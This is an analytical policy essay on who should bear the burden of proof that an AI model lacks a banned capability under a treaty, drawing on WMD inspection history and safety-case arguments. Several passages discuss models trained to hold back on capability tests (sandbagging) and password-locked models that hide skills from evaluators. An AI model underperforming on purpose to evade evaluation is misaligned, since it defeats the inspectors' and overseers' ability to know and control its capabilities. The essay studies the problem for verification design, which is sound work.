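The London Protocol of 1996 already requires states to prohibit the dumping of any waste at sea except the kinds listed in its Annex 1, such as material dredged from harbours (Article 4, in Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *1996 Protocol to the Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution*, 2016). The older convention of 1972 instead named the wastes that states could not dump. Under the Protocol, even a listed waste needs a permit, and the authority that issues it must pay particular attention to alternatives that would do less damage. Article 3 also requires states to take preventive measures when they have reason to believe a waste is likely to cause harm, even without conclusive evidence that it does.

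Under a list of forbidden wastes, anyone may dump a new waste until somebody shows that it is harmful and states add it to the list. Under the *reverse list*, which names the wastes that may be dumped, a new waste stays on land until the parties agree to add it.

Under the reverse list, a would-be dumper also doesn't have to prove that a waste lacks every harmful property, only that it is of a listed kind, which a laboratory can check. An AI treaty could similarly list kinds of model, such as those trained only on weather records, and require a permit for the rest. The negotiators would decide once whether a kind of model was safe enough, and each state would then only have to show that its model belonged to that kind. General language models, which cause most of the worry, would be the hardest to list.

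The Protocol is less demanding in other respects. Under Article 9 each state issues its own permits and reports every year what it has allowed. Article 10 exempts ships and aircraft with sovereign immunity, such as warships, though a state must ensure that they act consistently with the Protocol's purpose. The text in the IEA Database Project's *London Dumping Protocol* also lets a state declare on joining that no dispute about the precautionary rule can go to arbitration without its consent. Governments accepted the burden of proof but mostly kept the right to judge whether they had met it. An AI treaty with the same terms would exempt military models and let each state certify its other models itself, which would defeat the purpose of a treaty between rivals.

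Article 13 addresses the problem of unequal laboratories by promising training, equipment and technical advice to states that ask for them. The Protocol also took time to gather support. It was signed in November 1996 and came into force in March 2006, according to LegaCarta's *Protocol to the Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution by Dumping*.

### An inability argument, claim by claim

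A state that has to persuade others needs a way to present its argument. One option is the *safety case*, used in industries with dangerous equipment, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The system's owner keeps it up to date from the first design until the system is scrapped. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, discusses safety cases as a way to bring together evidence about a model, its security and its management when officials decide whether to allow the model above a threshold.

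The simplest safety case for AI is an *inability argument*, which holds that the model could not do the harm even with no safeguards at all. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) contains a short sketch of one, with a warning that such a case might not be sound even for models of the near future. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked one out in detail for hacking. The argument runs as follows:

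1. The main claim is that the model creates no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The developer divides it into one claim about familiar kinds of attack and another about new kinds.
2. For familiar attacks, the developer lists scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the model must not raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding or exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure.
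3. The developer chooses tasks to stand in for each scenario, such as *capture-the-flag* puzzles, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text. Experiments or expert estimates of how well an apprentice would do set the score the model must stay below.
4. Testers run the tasks in several ways, with the model working alone and with people using its help, and the model stays below that score.
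5. The developer argues that the tests did not underrate the model, either because the testers did too little to draw out its abilities or because the model held back. Records of the testers' attempts, including further training, support this claim, and independent reviewers check them.

The developer concentrates on the easiest scenarios, reasoning that a model that cannot help with a simple attack is unlikely to help with a sophisticated one. At each step it also records *defeaters*, reasons why the claim might be false. For example, the developer wants to release the model, so testers may be tempted to pick tasks that it does badly.

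The fifth step is the weakest, partly because testers lack a state's restricted assets, such as secret software flaws. Goemans and colleagues suggest compensating by setting the pass marks conservatively, so the proof of absence depends on a safety margin. They also assume, without evidence, that too little effort and deliberate underperformance are the only ways a test can fall short.

The template would need changes before a treaty could use it, because it concerns a company that releases a model to the public. To deal with new kinds of attack, it relies on the developer to monitor how people use the model and to take it offline if something goes wrong. A rival government cannot monitor a state's secret use of a model. Goemans and colleagues also treat deliberate underperformance as hypothetical and as less relevant to misuse by outsiders, but under a treaty, the state itself might have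 trained the model to underperform.

An argument also becomes less certain with each claim it depends on. The template treats each claim as true or false, and Goemans and colleagues recommend that later versions attach probabilities. Suppose a case depends on six claims: that the scenarios are complete, the tasks suitable, the pass marks right, the set-ups sufficient, the results accurate, and the elicitation good enough. If each is 95% likely and they are independent, the probability that all six hold is 74%. To reach 95% for the whole case, each claim would need a probability of about 99%. If one claim fails, the capability may still be absent, but the state hasn't proved it.

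Inability arguments are also ceasing to work for the strongest models. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, the researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted that they would fail within a year because models would acquire the abilities they were said to lack. Leading models have since done so for hacking. A company with such a model can argue instead that its safeguards prevent harm, but safeguards don't count under a ban on the capability itself, so the model should fail.

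### Proof about how the state built the model

A state could avoid the weakest step by basing its case mainly on training, where it has positive facts to prove. It could try to show that the model came from one declared training run, that the run used a stated amount of computation on stated data, and that nobody trained the model further. Only the third claim is a negative, and it is narrower than the claim that no method will ever bring out a skill.

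Inspectors could check the first two by repeating part of the work. Article VII of the draft treaty mentions this method, in which the agency reruns declared computations at its own facility. Suppose the state saves the model's weights at 1,000 points during training and gives inspectors a fingerprint of each set. The inspectors choose 300 of the stretches between these points at random and repeat them with the declared data and code. If the state had secretly used other data in one of the chosen stretches, the rerun would not reproduce the saved weights. A state that used other data in ten stretches of the full run would have about a 97% chance of being caught, but if it did so in only one, the chance would be 30%. The check would also require nearly a third as much computation as the original run.

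That gap matters because a small amount of training can be enough to bring out a skill, as experiments with password-locked models showed. The state could also train the model on the dangerous material after the declared run ended, so inspectors would still need to check the fingerprint of the model in use and account closely for the chips that could have retrained it.

Secrecy is also a problem here. Harack and colleagues consider computing hardware the easiest of the inputs to govern. They note that a state would find it extremely difficult to show that it had not copied a dataset, and that algorithms may be among its most sensitive secrets. A rerun requires both the data and the code, so inspectors would probably have to do it in the jointly verified data centre.

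Even if a state proves exactly what went into a model, inspectors must still judge whether a model built that way could have the banned capability, and nobody can yet calculate that. They can thoroughly test other models built from similar data at a similar scale. If any of those models has the capability, the state's proof of absence fails, even if its training records are accurate.

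## What happened when states had to prove they had no banned weapons

Some states have already had to prove that they lacked a banned weapon. After the Gulf War, Security Council resolutions required this of Iraq, which failed to convince the Council that its stocks were gone, although they were. The Chemical Weapons Convention required it of Syria, which also failed and was hiding weapons. South Africa and Iran had to prove it under agreements with the IAEA, which checks that states do not turn nuclear material into bombs. South Africa succeeded, while the doubts about Iran are still partly unresolved.

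### Iraq, 1991 to 2004

UN Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 required Iraq to accept the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles "under international supervision". Iraq had 15 days to declare what it held and where. The ban on its exports would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had done everything required, so unresolved questions counted against Iraq from the start.

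Iraq damaged its own case in the summer of 1991. According to its later declarations, Hussein Kamal, who ran its military industry, ordered staff that July to destroy the remaining weapons, and they did so with no inspectors present. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) reports that Iraq said it had also destroyed most of the documents. Iraq converted its main biological weapons plant to civilian use as a disguise and denied until July 1995 that it had ever had a biological programme. When Kamal defected that August, Iraq handed over boxes of weapons papers from his chicken farm and rewrote its declarations. After that, inspectors had little reason to trust any Iraqi statement.

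The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441* (2002) brought them back and gave Iraq "a final opportunity" to comply. Iraq had 30 days to submit a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration" of its weapons programmes. False statements or omissions, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further "material breach", a violation serious enough to put the 1991 ceasefire in question. According to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Saddam*, the inspectors told the Council on 19 December that the declaration contained little new information. US Secretary of State Colin Powell said the same day that its gaps were another material breach. But Iraq would also have had little new to declare if it had made no weapons since 1998.

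By March 2003 UNMOVIC had grouped about 100 open questions into 29 clusters. For each it listed what Iraq could do to settle the matter, so that nobody could demand more evidence later. It wrote that "the onus is clearly on Iraq" for the years without inspections. Inspectors had accounted for 817 of the 819 Scud missiles Iraq had imported, but some of that count relied on Iraqi claims they could not check independently, and about 50 warheads were missing from the remains. Iraq named fewer than 132 experts and technicians from its entire chemical programme, while the inspectors' files listed more than 325 people at one site.

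The most alarming gap was anthrax. The inspectors had credible information that Iraq had moved about 10,000 litres of it away from the production plant during the war. Iraq said it had destroyed its anthrax at the plant in July and August 1991. The inspectors thought this improbable, because Iraq was then expecting inspections and clearing the plant of evidence. They concluded there was a "strong presumption" that the 10,000 litres had survived and might still exist.

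Searches could not settle such questions. The inspectors found no underground weapons plant, but they acknowledged that they might have missed a hidden entrance or arrived after Iraq had dismantled one. Hans Blix told the Council on 7 March, in remarks reproduced by the Acronym Institute, that he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors. Interviews had yielded little. UN News' *Iraq destroys six more banned missiles* reported that nobody except the people Iraq had put forward would talk without a tape recorder or an Iraqi witness. Iraq offered that month to help measure how much anthrax and VX nerve agent it had destroyed, but UNMOVIC doubted that an earlier proposal to examine the anthrax site with advanced technology would resolve the issue.

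The Congressional Research Service (2003) summarized the inspectors' reports as finding that Iraq cooperated well on process but gave little substantive evidence of disarmament. Council members seemed to agree that Iraq had not cooperated fully, but they disagreed on whether to continue the inspections or go to war. The United States and Britain drafted a resolution that cited false statements and omissions in Iraq's declaration, withdrew it for lack of support, and invaded on 20 March.

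The Iraq Survey Group then searched the country with the powers of an occupier. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and it found a small number of old, abandoned munitions but no credible sign that production had resumed. The Washington Times (2005) described reports by US teams that staff had chemically deactivated the missing anthrax and dumped it near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces. The staff were too afraid of the regime to admit this, so officials denied for years that the anthrax had existed. Iraq's account was false, as the UN inspectors believed, but they wrongly inferred that the anthrax was still there.

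Saddam also had reasons to leave it unclear whether Iraq had banned weapons. *Regime Strategic Intent*, a section of the Iraq Survey Group's report, concludes that he wanted to end the sanctions while keeping the expertise to rebuild his weapons, mainly because of Iran. According to RFE/RL, the investigators found that he was deliberately ambiguous to deter Iran, and that many of his senior officers were unsure until late 2002 whether Iraq had such weapons. Some of this evidence comes from prisoners who feared prosecution, and the investigators warn that they had reasons to shade their answers.

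Even the occupation of Iraq did not completely prove that the country had no banned weapons. The Survey Group could not examine every ammunition depot, and the Iraq Inquiry records that its head, Charles Duelfer, left open "the possibility (though small) of remaining WMD". Iraq could never have met a standard of proof that an occupying army with full access to the country failed to meet.

### Syria, from 2013

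Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack at Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. Article III of the convention required Syria to declare all its chemical weapons and the places where it had made them, and UN Security Council Resolution 2118 required it to cooperate fully with the OPCW. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and handed them over by June 2014.

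An OPCW team then spent a decade trying to establish whether Syria had declared everything. Laboratories found traces of nerve agents or their ingredients in samples from sites where Syria had declared no such work. Syria changed its explanations and amended the declaration many times. The team raised 26 issues and had resolved only seven by the time the government fell. The OPCW regularly told the Security Council that it could not consider the declaration accurate and complete.

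Article IX of the Convention also imposes a more direct duty to prove compliance. Any party may demand a *challenge inspection* of a site in another party's territory, and the inspected state must make "every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance". It may shield military secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, but if it restricts access, it must address the concern another way. Article IX does not presume a state guilty if its evidence falls short, and the OPCW's Executive Council decides what follows. No state requested a challenge inspection anywhere, including Syria, in the Convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how much evidence would have been enough.

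The consequences for Syria were mild. Aircraft dropped sarin on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, killing more than 80 people, and UN and OPCW investigators blamed the Syrian government. Russia vetoed further action in the Security Council. The Convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, eight years after it joined.

President Assad fled in December 2024, and the new government opened the sites. Its representative told the Security Council in June 2026 that OPCW inspectors had made 32 visits and received over 60,000 pages of records (UN News, *Syria*). In May 2026 a team visiting undeclared sites found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions. They included aerial bombs of the type dropped on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017 (ABC Color, *ONU ve un avance "trascendental" el hallazgo de armas químicas*, 2026) and rockets of the type used at Ghouta (Global Issues, *Undeclared chemical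 weapons found in Syria*, 2026). By September the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of at least 42 of the bombs (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026).

The OPCW's doubts were therefore correct. The total is still unknown, and France told the Security Council that the finds had only begun to reveal the hidden programme. The new government has an interest in blaming its predecessor, and Russia questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning responsibility, but inspectors could examine the weapons themselves, not just documents.

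Before 2024, Syria's record looked much like Iraq's in 2003. Both governments had lied, changed their stories and failed to account for known materials. The strongest reason to think Syria still had chemical weapons was that people there were dying of sarin after the government had supposedly given up all its chemical weapons. Inspectors had no comparable evidence about Iraq.

### Iran and the wording of paragraph 19

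States that have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material to the IAEA and let inspectors check it. Under paragraph 19 of the model for these agreements, a 1972 document called INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's Board of Governors may act without proof of a diversion if it finds that the Agency "is not able to verify" that the state has not diverted material to weapons. The Board can report the state to the Security Council, and the Agency can cut off assistance.

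Under the paragraph, the Board "may" act but does not have to. It must consider how much assurance the inspections have already given and allow the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The Board used this finding against North Korea in April 1993, after the country's declared plutonium did not match the Agency's analysis of its samples. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Baker (2023) found in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the nuclear inspection system was designed around declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon before 1991 while under inspection. States then negotiated an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access, and Baker reports no known major failures where it applies. Iran stopped applying the Protocol in February 2021.

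Inspectors found uranium particles at Iranian sites that Iran had never declared as nuclear. Iran had the burden of explaining where the uranium came from and where it was now, but the IAEA did not find its explanations technically credible. In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that three of the sites had belonged to a secret nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. It could not determine whether the material had been used up, had been mixed with declared stocks or was still hidden.

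On 12 June 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran's failure to cooperate was a breach of its agreement. It found separately that the Agency's inability to verify that there had been no diversion raised questions for the Security Council. The Board did not find that Iran was building a bomb, and the Agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said a few days later that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to do so.

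Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Israel had planned its attack long before the vote, so the Board did not cause it, but the war ended any chance for Iran to reassure the Board. Iran suspended cooperation in July. Before the attack, inspectors had counted more than 400 kilograms of Iranian uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. By the autumn they could no longer say where it was. The evidence for the old secret work is strong, but the bombing made it harder to settle whether Iran was hiding material in 2025.

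### South Africa, from 1991

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and its agreement with the IAEA contained the same paragraph 19. That autumn, South Africa declared its nuclear material without mentioning that much of the enriched uranium had come out of bombs. The IAEA's member states asked the Agency to check that the declaration was complete.

Inspectors started with the plant that had enriched the uranium. They compared the amount it could have produced, according to its operating records, with the amount South Africa declared. The figures did not match at first, but after studying the records further the inspectors were satisfied that the declaration was consistent with the plant's output. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and taken them apart. The government had shredded many of the design and policy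 papers, but the inspectors needed the records of how much uranium had gone into the bombs and come out again, and those survived.

South Africa let the inspectors visit former weapons buildings and question staff, and offered access to other places they wanted to see. The inspectors also watched workers make the test shafts in the Kalahari Desert unusable. Later in 1993 the Agency reported that it had found no indication that the inventory was incomplete or that the weapons programme had not ended, but it did not claim to have proved absence. South Africa met its burden because its figures were consistent and full access turned up nothing to contradict them.

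South Africa's government wanted to be believed because apartheid was ending and it hoped to trade normally again. A state that still fears a neighbour has less reason to open its files. South Africa's case is therefore poor evidence that a treaty can force an unwilling government to be open.

### What the cases imply for the rules

UNMOVIC carried out more than 700 inspections in Iraq in under four months, but the people who had dumped the anthrax could have quickly explained what happened to it. Syria kept its weapons secrets for ten years, and they began to come out within 18 months of a change of government. Both cases suggest that an AI treaty should reward engineers as well as governments for disclosure, for instance by protecting staff who correct a false declaration.

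When honest states have lost their records, a failure to prove disarmament is weaker evidence of a hidden weapon. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of states hiding a weapon fail to prove that they have none, and that inspectors initially put the chance that a state is hiding one at 30%. If honest states kept their records and only 10% of them fail, a failure raises that estimate to 79%. If they burned their records and 60% fail, it rises only to 39%. A treaty should therefore make unsupervised destruction a breach in itself. An AI treaty should forbid a state to delete a restricted model or its training logs without inspectors present, even when the treaty requires the deletion. Otherwise a state that complies in private may be unable to prove it, as Iraq was.

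Resolution 1441 offered little between another report to the Council and the "serious consequences" it threatened, and sanctions were already in force. UNMOVIC had suggested a middle course of using stronger long-term monitoring to compensate for questions that nobody could resolve. In Syria, the response was so weak that the government could tolerate it for a decade. A treaty could instead match the response to the type of evidence. Missing records would lead to closer monitoring, physical evidence that contradicts a declaration would lead to temporary restrictions, and a successful test for the banned capability would count as a breach.

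A government might want its rivals to believe it has a secret hacking model, much as Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to fear his weapons. Inspectors would then get evasive answers and be refused access even if no such model existed. A confidential process could help, because the state could satisfy the inspectors without revealing to its rivals that it had no such model. The inspectors would have to publish the same short statement for every state that passed, with no details of their findings.

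### Material can be counted

In all four cases, inspectors were looking for physical things. They could count missiles, estimate how much anthrax a given supply of growth medium would yield, and calculate how much uranium a plant could have enriched. They could even state their doubts as quantities, such as two missiles or 10,000 litres. Inspectors could track training compute in a similar way, by accounting for chips and the hours they run, but they have no comparable way to calculate how much of a capability is missing from a declaration.

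Some weapons also expire. UNMOVIC judged that any botulinum toxin left from 1991 would have lost most or all of its strength by 2003, so part of the danger had gone whether or not Iraq was telling the truth. Model weights do not decay, and a state can copy them without using up any material, so inspectors who watch one copy being destroyed cannot tell from that whether others remain.

The Iraq Survey Group's findings also show that compliance depends on what a treaty bans. The group found no militarily significant stocks of banned weapons, but it judged that Iraq could probably have produced large quantities of mustard agent within three to six months. If the resolutions had banned the ability to make mustard agent, Iraq would have been in breach even with no weapons, and so would most countries with a chemical industry. An AI treaty that bans a capability is closer to such a ban than to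 Resolution 687.

An honest government may also not know what its AI models can do. South Africa's engineers knew how many bombs they had built, so they could tell the inspectors. AI developers who open every log and answer every question can show how they built a model and what they have tried, but the elicitation gap remains because they don't know what a better method would draw out of the model.

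## Comparing the four designs by their errors, costs and incentives

After reading every log and running every test, inspectors will still have some doubt about a model. A treaty has to set how much doubt is acceptable, and that depends on how much harm would come from clearing a model that has the banned capability and from restricting one that lacks it.

### The probability at which a restriction pays

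Let C be the cost of a needless restriction, H the harm from a missed capability, and P the probability that the model has the capability. Clearing the model costs P × H on average, and restricting it costs (1 − P) × C. Restricting is cheaper when

P > C / (C + H)

The line depends only on the ratio of H to C. For four ratios, the table shows the line and how sensitive a single test with no false alarms must be for a clean result to bring a model below it. The last two columns use the earlier starting probabilities of 30%, for a model inspectors know little about, and 2%, for one with good records of how the state built it.

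| H as a multiple of C | Restrict above | Sensitivity needed from 30% | Sensitivity needed from 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | No test needed | No test needed |
| 10 | 9.1% | 77% | No test needed |
| 100 | 1.0% | 97.7% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 95% |

A clean result from the 80% test leaves a 7.9% probability that the model has the capability, which is low enough if H is 10 times C and far too high if H is 1,000 times C. A single test can't realistically meet the stricter requirement, which calls for a sensitivity of about 99.8%. To show with 95% confidence that a test's sensitivity is above 77%, testers would have to detect the capability in 12 different reference models without a miss. To show 99.8%, they would need well over a thousand such models. Clean results from four 80% tests would also meet the requirement, but only if no two of the tests shared a blind spot.

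Any standard of proof implies a judgment about how bad a missed capability is compared with a needless restriction. Requiring the declaring state to show that absence is 95% likely implies that a missed capability is 19 times as bad. Requiring the accuser to show that presence is 95% likely reverses that ratio. Few governments would defend the reversed ratio for a model that can help someone start a pandemic.

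C depends on the restriction. Suppose H is 10 times the cost of destroying a harmless model, and close monitoring costs a hundredth as much as destruction. The threshold is then 9.1% for destruction and about 0.1% for monitoring, so inspectors should monitor a model at 7.9% but not destroy it. This assumes that monitoring would prevent the harm. If it did so only half the time, the monitoring threshold would rise to 0.2%.

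### Who would set the numbers

Doctors can estimate how many people a pathogen might kill, and economists can estimate what a model is worth, but neither can say how much risk of death to accept for that value. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) draws the same lesson from nuclear arms control. Technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable answers, and political leaders decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate.

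The state that owns the model is a poor judge even if it is honest. Suppose that H is 1,000 times C for the world as a whole, and that the owner bears all of C but only a fiftieth of H. For the owner, H is then only 20 times C, so it would clear any model with a probability below 4.8%, while the threshold for the world as a whole is 0.1%.

Rival governments need to agree only on how sensitive the test must be, not on C, H or the starting probability separately. A government with a starting probability of 30% that puts H at 10 times C needs a sensitivity of 77%. One with a starting probability of 5% that puts H at 100 times C needs 81%, so a test with 81% sensitivity would satisfy both.

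### One declared model under each design

Suppose a treaty bans models that can complete hacking tasks that would take a skilled person 40 hours. A state declares a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the longest tasks it completes in the inspectors' test would take that person 8 hours. If the inspectors initially thought there was a 30% chance that the model had the banned capability, and the test detects that capability 80% of the time when it is present, this result lowers the chance to 7.9%.

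With an elicitation standard alone, the state gets its certificate if the record shows that the inspectors finished the agreed work and the model scored below the pass mark. The FLOP count plays no part, and nobody has to agree on a probability. A dishonest state would negotiate for a small token budget and no right for inspectors to retrain the model, then train the model to hold back on hacking tasks. If that cut the test's sensitivity to 20%, the same clean result would leave a probability of about 26% that the model exceeds the limit, and the state would still get the same certificate.

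Under a safety margin alone, the parties might allow a factor of two for growth before the next test and another factor of two for methods nobody has tried. The action line is then 10 hours, and a model that reached 8 hours stays unrestricted until the next test. Because the parties judge a model by its score, a dishonest state would try to lower that score. An honest state whose model reached 12 hours would face restrictions, while a state whose model could do 60-hour tasks but showed only 8 hours in testing would not.

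A presumption set at 10²⁵ FLOP covers the model whatever its test score. If the model has 250 billion parameters and the state trained it on 20 trillion tokens, the European Commission's approximation gives 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and an error of 30% would still leave the count at twice the threshold. Inspectors could know this before training finished, when there would be no finished model to test. The clean test is enough to rebut the presumption if the standard is 10%, but at 5% the state also needs evidence about how it built the model. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the run would be 30 times the cap, and a test result would matter only if the state had obtained an exception.

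A dishonest state would try to evade the compute count, for example by dividing the run among several companies or countries, or by training a small model on the outputs of a large one that it never declared. It could also wait for training methods to improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, a legal run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP will match this model after about 13 months.

If the only rule is that the state must prove absence to a 95% standard, the clean test is not enough. The state keeps the model only if reliable records of how it was built bring the probability that it has the banned capability down to 0.4%. The decision then depends mostly on those records, so a dishonest state would forge them or not declare the model at all.

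With all four designs in one treaty, the case would run like this:

1. The FLOP count triggers the presumption, and the parties put the weights under joint seal.
2. The state files a claim that the capability is absent, together with its training records.
3. Inspectors run the agreed protocol, including retraining.
4. They compare the result with the 10-hour action line, and the model passes with 8.
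5. The judges combine the clean test with the records, reach 0.4%, and issue a certificate with an expiry date.

That 0.4% probability is low enough for parties that put H at up to about 245 times C. If they put it at 1,000 times, the state would also need a clean result from a second 80% test without the same blind spots, which would bring the probability down to 0.08%. A dishonest state would have to tell consistent lies to the inspectors who count chips, those who check records and those who retrain the model, so it might well decide that hiding the whole project was easier.

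### The same rules applied to a thousand models

One case cannot show how often a rule goes wrong, so consider an invented example in which states declare 1,000 models above the compute line and 300 of them have the banned capability. The test misses 60 of the 300. A margin catches 45 of those 60 but also restricts 175 of the 700 harmless models. States can produce convincing building records for 60% of harmless models and can forge them for 10% of capable ones. The table gives the mistakes each rule would make and their total cost, in units of C.

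| Rule | Capable models cleared | Harmless models restricted | Cost if H = 10 C | Cost if H = 100 C | Cost if H = 1,000 C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation standard alone | 60 | 0 | 600 | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| Standard with a margin | 15 | 175 | 325 | 1,675 | 15,175 |
| State must supply a clean test and records | 6 | 280 | 340 | 880 | 6,280 |
| All four designs | 1.5 | 385 | 400 | 535 | 1,885 |
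| Irrebuttable presumption | 0 | 700 | 700 | 700 | 700 |

The third row covers both a rebuttable presumption and a burden of proof on the state, since every model in the example is above the compute line. With these numbers, the elicitation standard alone has the lowest total cost while H is less than about 4 times C. The margin has the lowest cost up to about 12 times C, the demand for records up to about 23, the full combination up to about 210, and a flat ban beyond that. The ban restricts 315 harmless models on top of the 385 that the full combination restricts, but it also stops the 1.5 capable models that the combination misses. Above a ratio of about 210, missing those 1.5 models costs more than restricting the extra 315.

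So negotiators may disagree about the design because they fear different harms. A government worried about engineered pandemics and one worried about propaganda could accept the same facts and still be right to want different designs. A treaty could use different designs for different capabilities.

The zero in the last row is too generous, because it covers only declared models and rests on the assumption that nothing below the compute line is dangerous. The table also leaves out how each rule would change the states' behaviour.

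### What each rule rewards

When any clean result clears a model, choosing the weak test raises a state's chance of keeping its model by 15 percentage points, as calculated earlier, if the state doesn't know what the model can do. That figure is an average, and the gain differs between states that own a capable model and states that don't. The table gives the chance of keeping the model with a test of 30% or 80% sensitivity under two rules. One accepts any clean result, and the other presumes the model is capable until the probability that it is falls below 10%.

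| Rule and model | Weak test (30%) | Strong test (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any clean result clears, harmless model | 100% | 100% |
| Any clean result clears, capable model | 70% | 20% |
| Presumption stands above 10%, harmless model | 0% | 100% |
| Presumption stands above 10%, capable model | 0% | 20% |

Under the first rule, the owner of a harmless model gains nothing from the better test and will pick the cheaper one, while the owner of a capable model has a strong reason to prefer the worse one. Under the presumption, the owner of a harmless model can keep it only by paying for the better test, which makes that test worth the money to states with harmless models.

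The owner of a capable model would also choose the strong test, because a 20% chance of passing is better than none. A penalty for filing a claim that the test then disproves would change that. If the penalty exceeds a quarter of the model's value to the state, the 80% risk of exposure outweighs the 20% chance of success, so the state does better to accept the restriction without filing. An honest state that is unsure of its model would still file. It has a 24% chance of failing the test, so a penalty of about a quarter of the model's value would reduce its expected gain only from 76% of that value to 70%. The treaty should therefore penalize disproved claims but let states choose not to file.

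Stricter rules also make hiding more attractive. A state that knows its model has the capability has a 20% chance of keeping it if it declares, so it will hide the model if it thinks its chance of escaping detection is higher. Under a flat ban, the owner of a harmless model also has a reason to hide it, since declaring it means losing it. Stricter designs therefore need better ways to find undeclared models.

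The rules also affect the accuser's incentives. If the accuser must prove that the capability is present, it wants the inspectors to test as well as they can, but if the accused state must prove absence, the accuser can win by casting doubt on every test, however good. An elicitation standard limits this tactic because both sides have already agreed which test counts.

### Which cause of the elicitation gap each design covers

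Tests can miss a capability because testers try too little, because a better testing method comes later, or because the model performs below its ability, and none of the four designs deals with all three problems.

| Design | Too little effort or wrong tools | Methods invented later | Model holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation standard | Strong: the parties fix the effort and tools | Weak: only expiry dates and retests help | Partial: retraining works on tasks it covers |
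| Safety margin | Partial: absorbs a shortfall of known size | Good for steady progress, poor for sudden jumps | Weak: a model can hide more than the margin |
| Presumption of capability | Strong: a poor test does not lift it | Good until the state rebuts it, weak afterwards | Strong if the rebuttal rests on how the state built the model |
| Burden of proof on the declaring state | Strong: the state loses by testing badly | Weak: nobody can prove what future methods will do | Partial: the state may have trained the model to hide |

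Techniques developed after a test are the hardest source of error to cover with evidence, because no evidence about them exists yet. A safety margin can allow for them in advance, and an expiring certificate can correct for them later. A treaty that relies only on a presumption and a burden of proof would have to reassess every cleared model whenever a better technique appeared.

A measured score is least useful when the model is holding back, so the designs that start from a score need to be combined with one that doesn't. That design relies on facts about the training run, which are also the facts that states and companies most want to keep secret.

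### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismology could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so each side would sometimes have to let the other's inspectors visit the site. Daley recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and that Washington asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording.

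Neither number could be called correct, because both left most of the doubt in place and each visit gave the visitors a chance to spy. If a year produced 20 unexplained tremors, one of them from a bomb, and inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would have a 15% chance of finding the bomb and seven visits a 35% chance. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed such inspections.

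Daley thinks this problem will be worse for limits on AI. To check that a training run stayed under a threshold, a monitor may want to know how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what data they exchange. The same information can show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings do military work. Better AI makes the monitor's job easier, but it also lets a rival learn more from records it collected years earlier.

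He describes a loop in which a state that fears spying restricts what inspectors see, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. The doubts can be genuine and still serve a political purpose. For example, a nuclear test in a large enough underground cavity does produce a weaker seismic signal. Opponents of a complete test ban assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters stressed how hard such a test would be to carry out.

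To slow the loop, Daley proposes that monitoring systems separate the fact to be checked from everything else, in a way the inspected state can verify for itself. He calls this *filterability* and admits that nobody knows whether it would hold against a determined government. He also wants the parties to jointly test possible ways of cheating before they bargain, so that new objections have to rest on evidence. Scientists in the Group of Scientific Experts did this for nuclear tests, but it took them two decades. Their work later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

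His example is an agreement to declare and monitor large training runs, which is much more limited than a ban on a capability. A ban would require more access, because inspectors would need the weights and permission to retrain them. His example also assumes that both governments want a warning of what the other is doing, but a state that expects a small lead to become permanent would not.

The four designs differ in the secrets a state may have to reveal. A presumption needs a count of chip-hours, while an elicitation standard or a margin needs access to the model itself. Proving how the state built the model can expose its data and code. One advantage of a rebuttable presumption is that the state decides how much to reveal. It can open its records, or keep them closed and accept the restriction, which it will do if it values its secrets more than the model.

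### What laboratories have accepted

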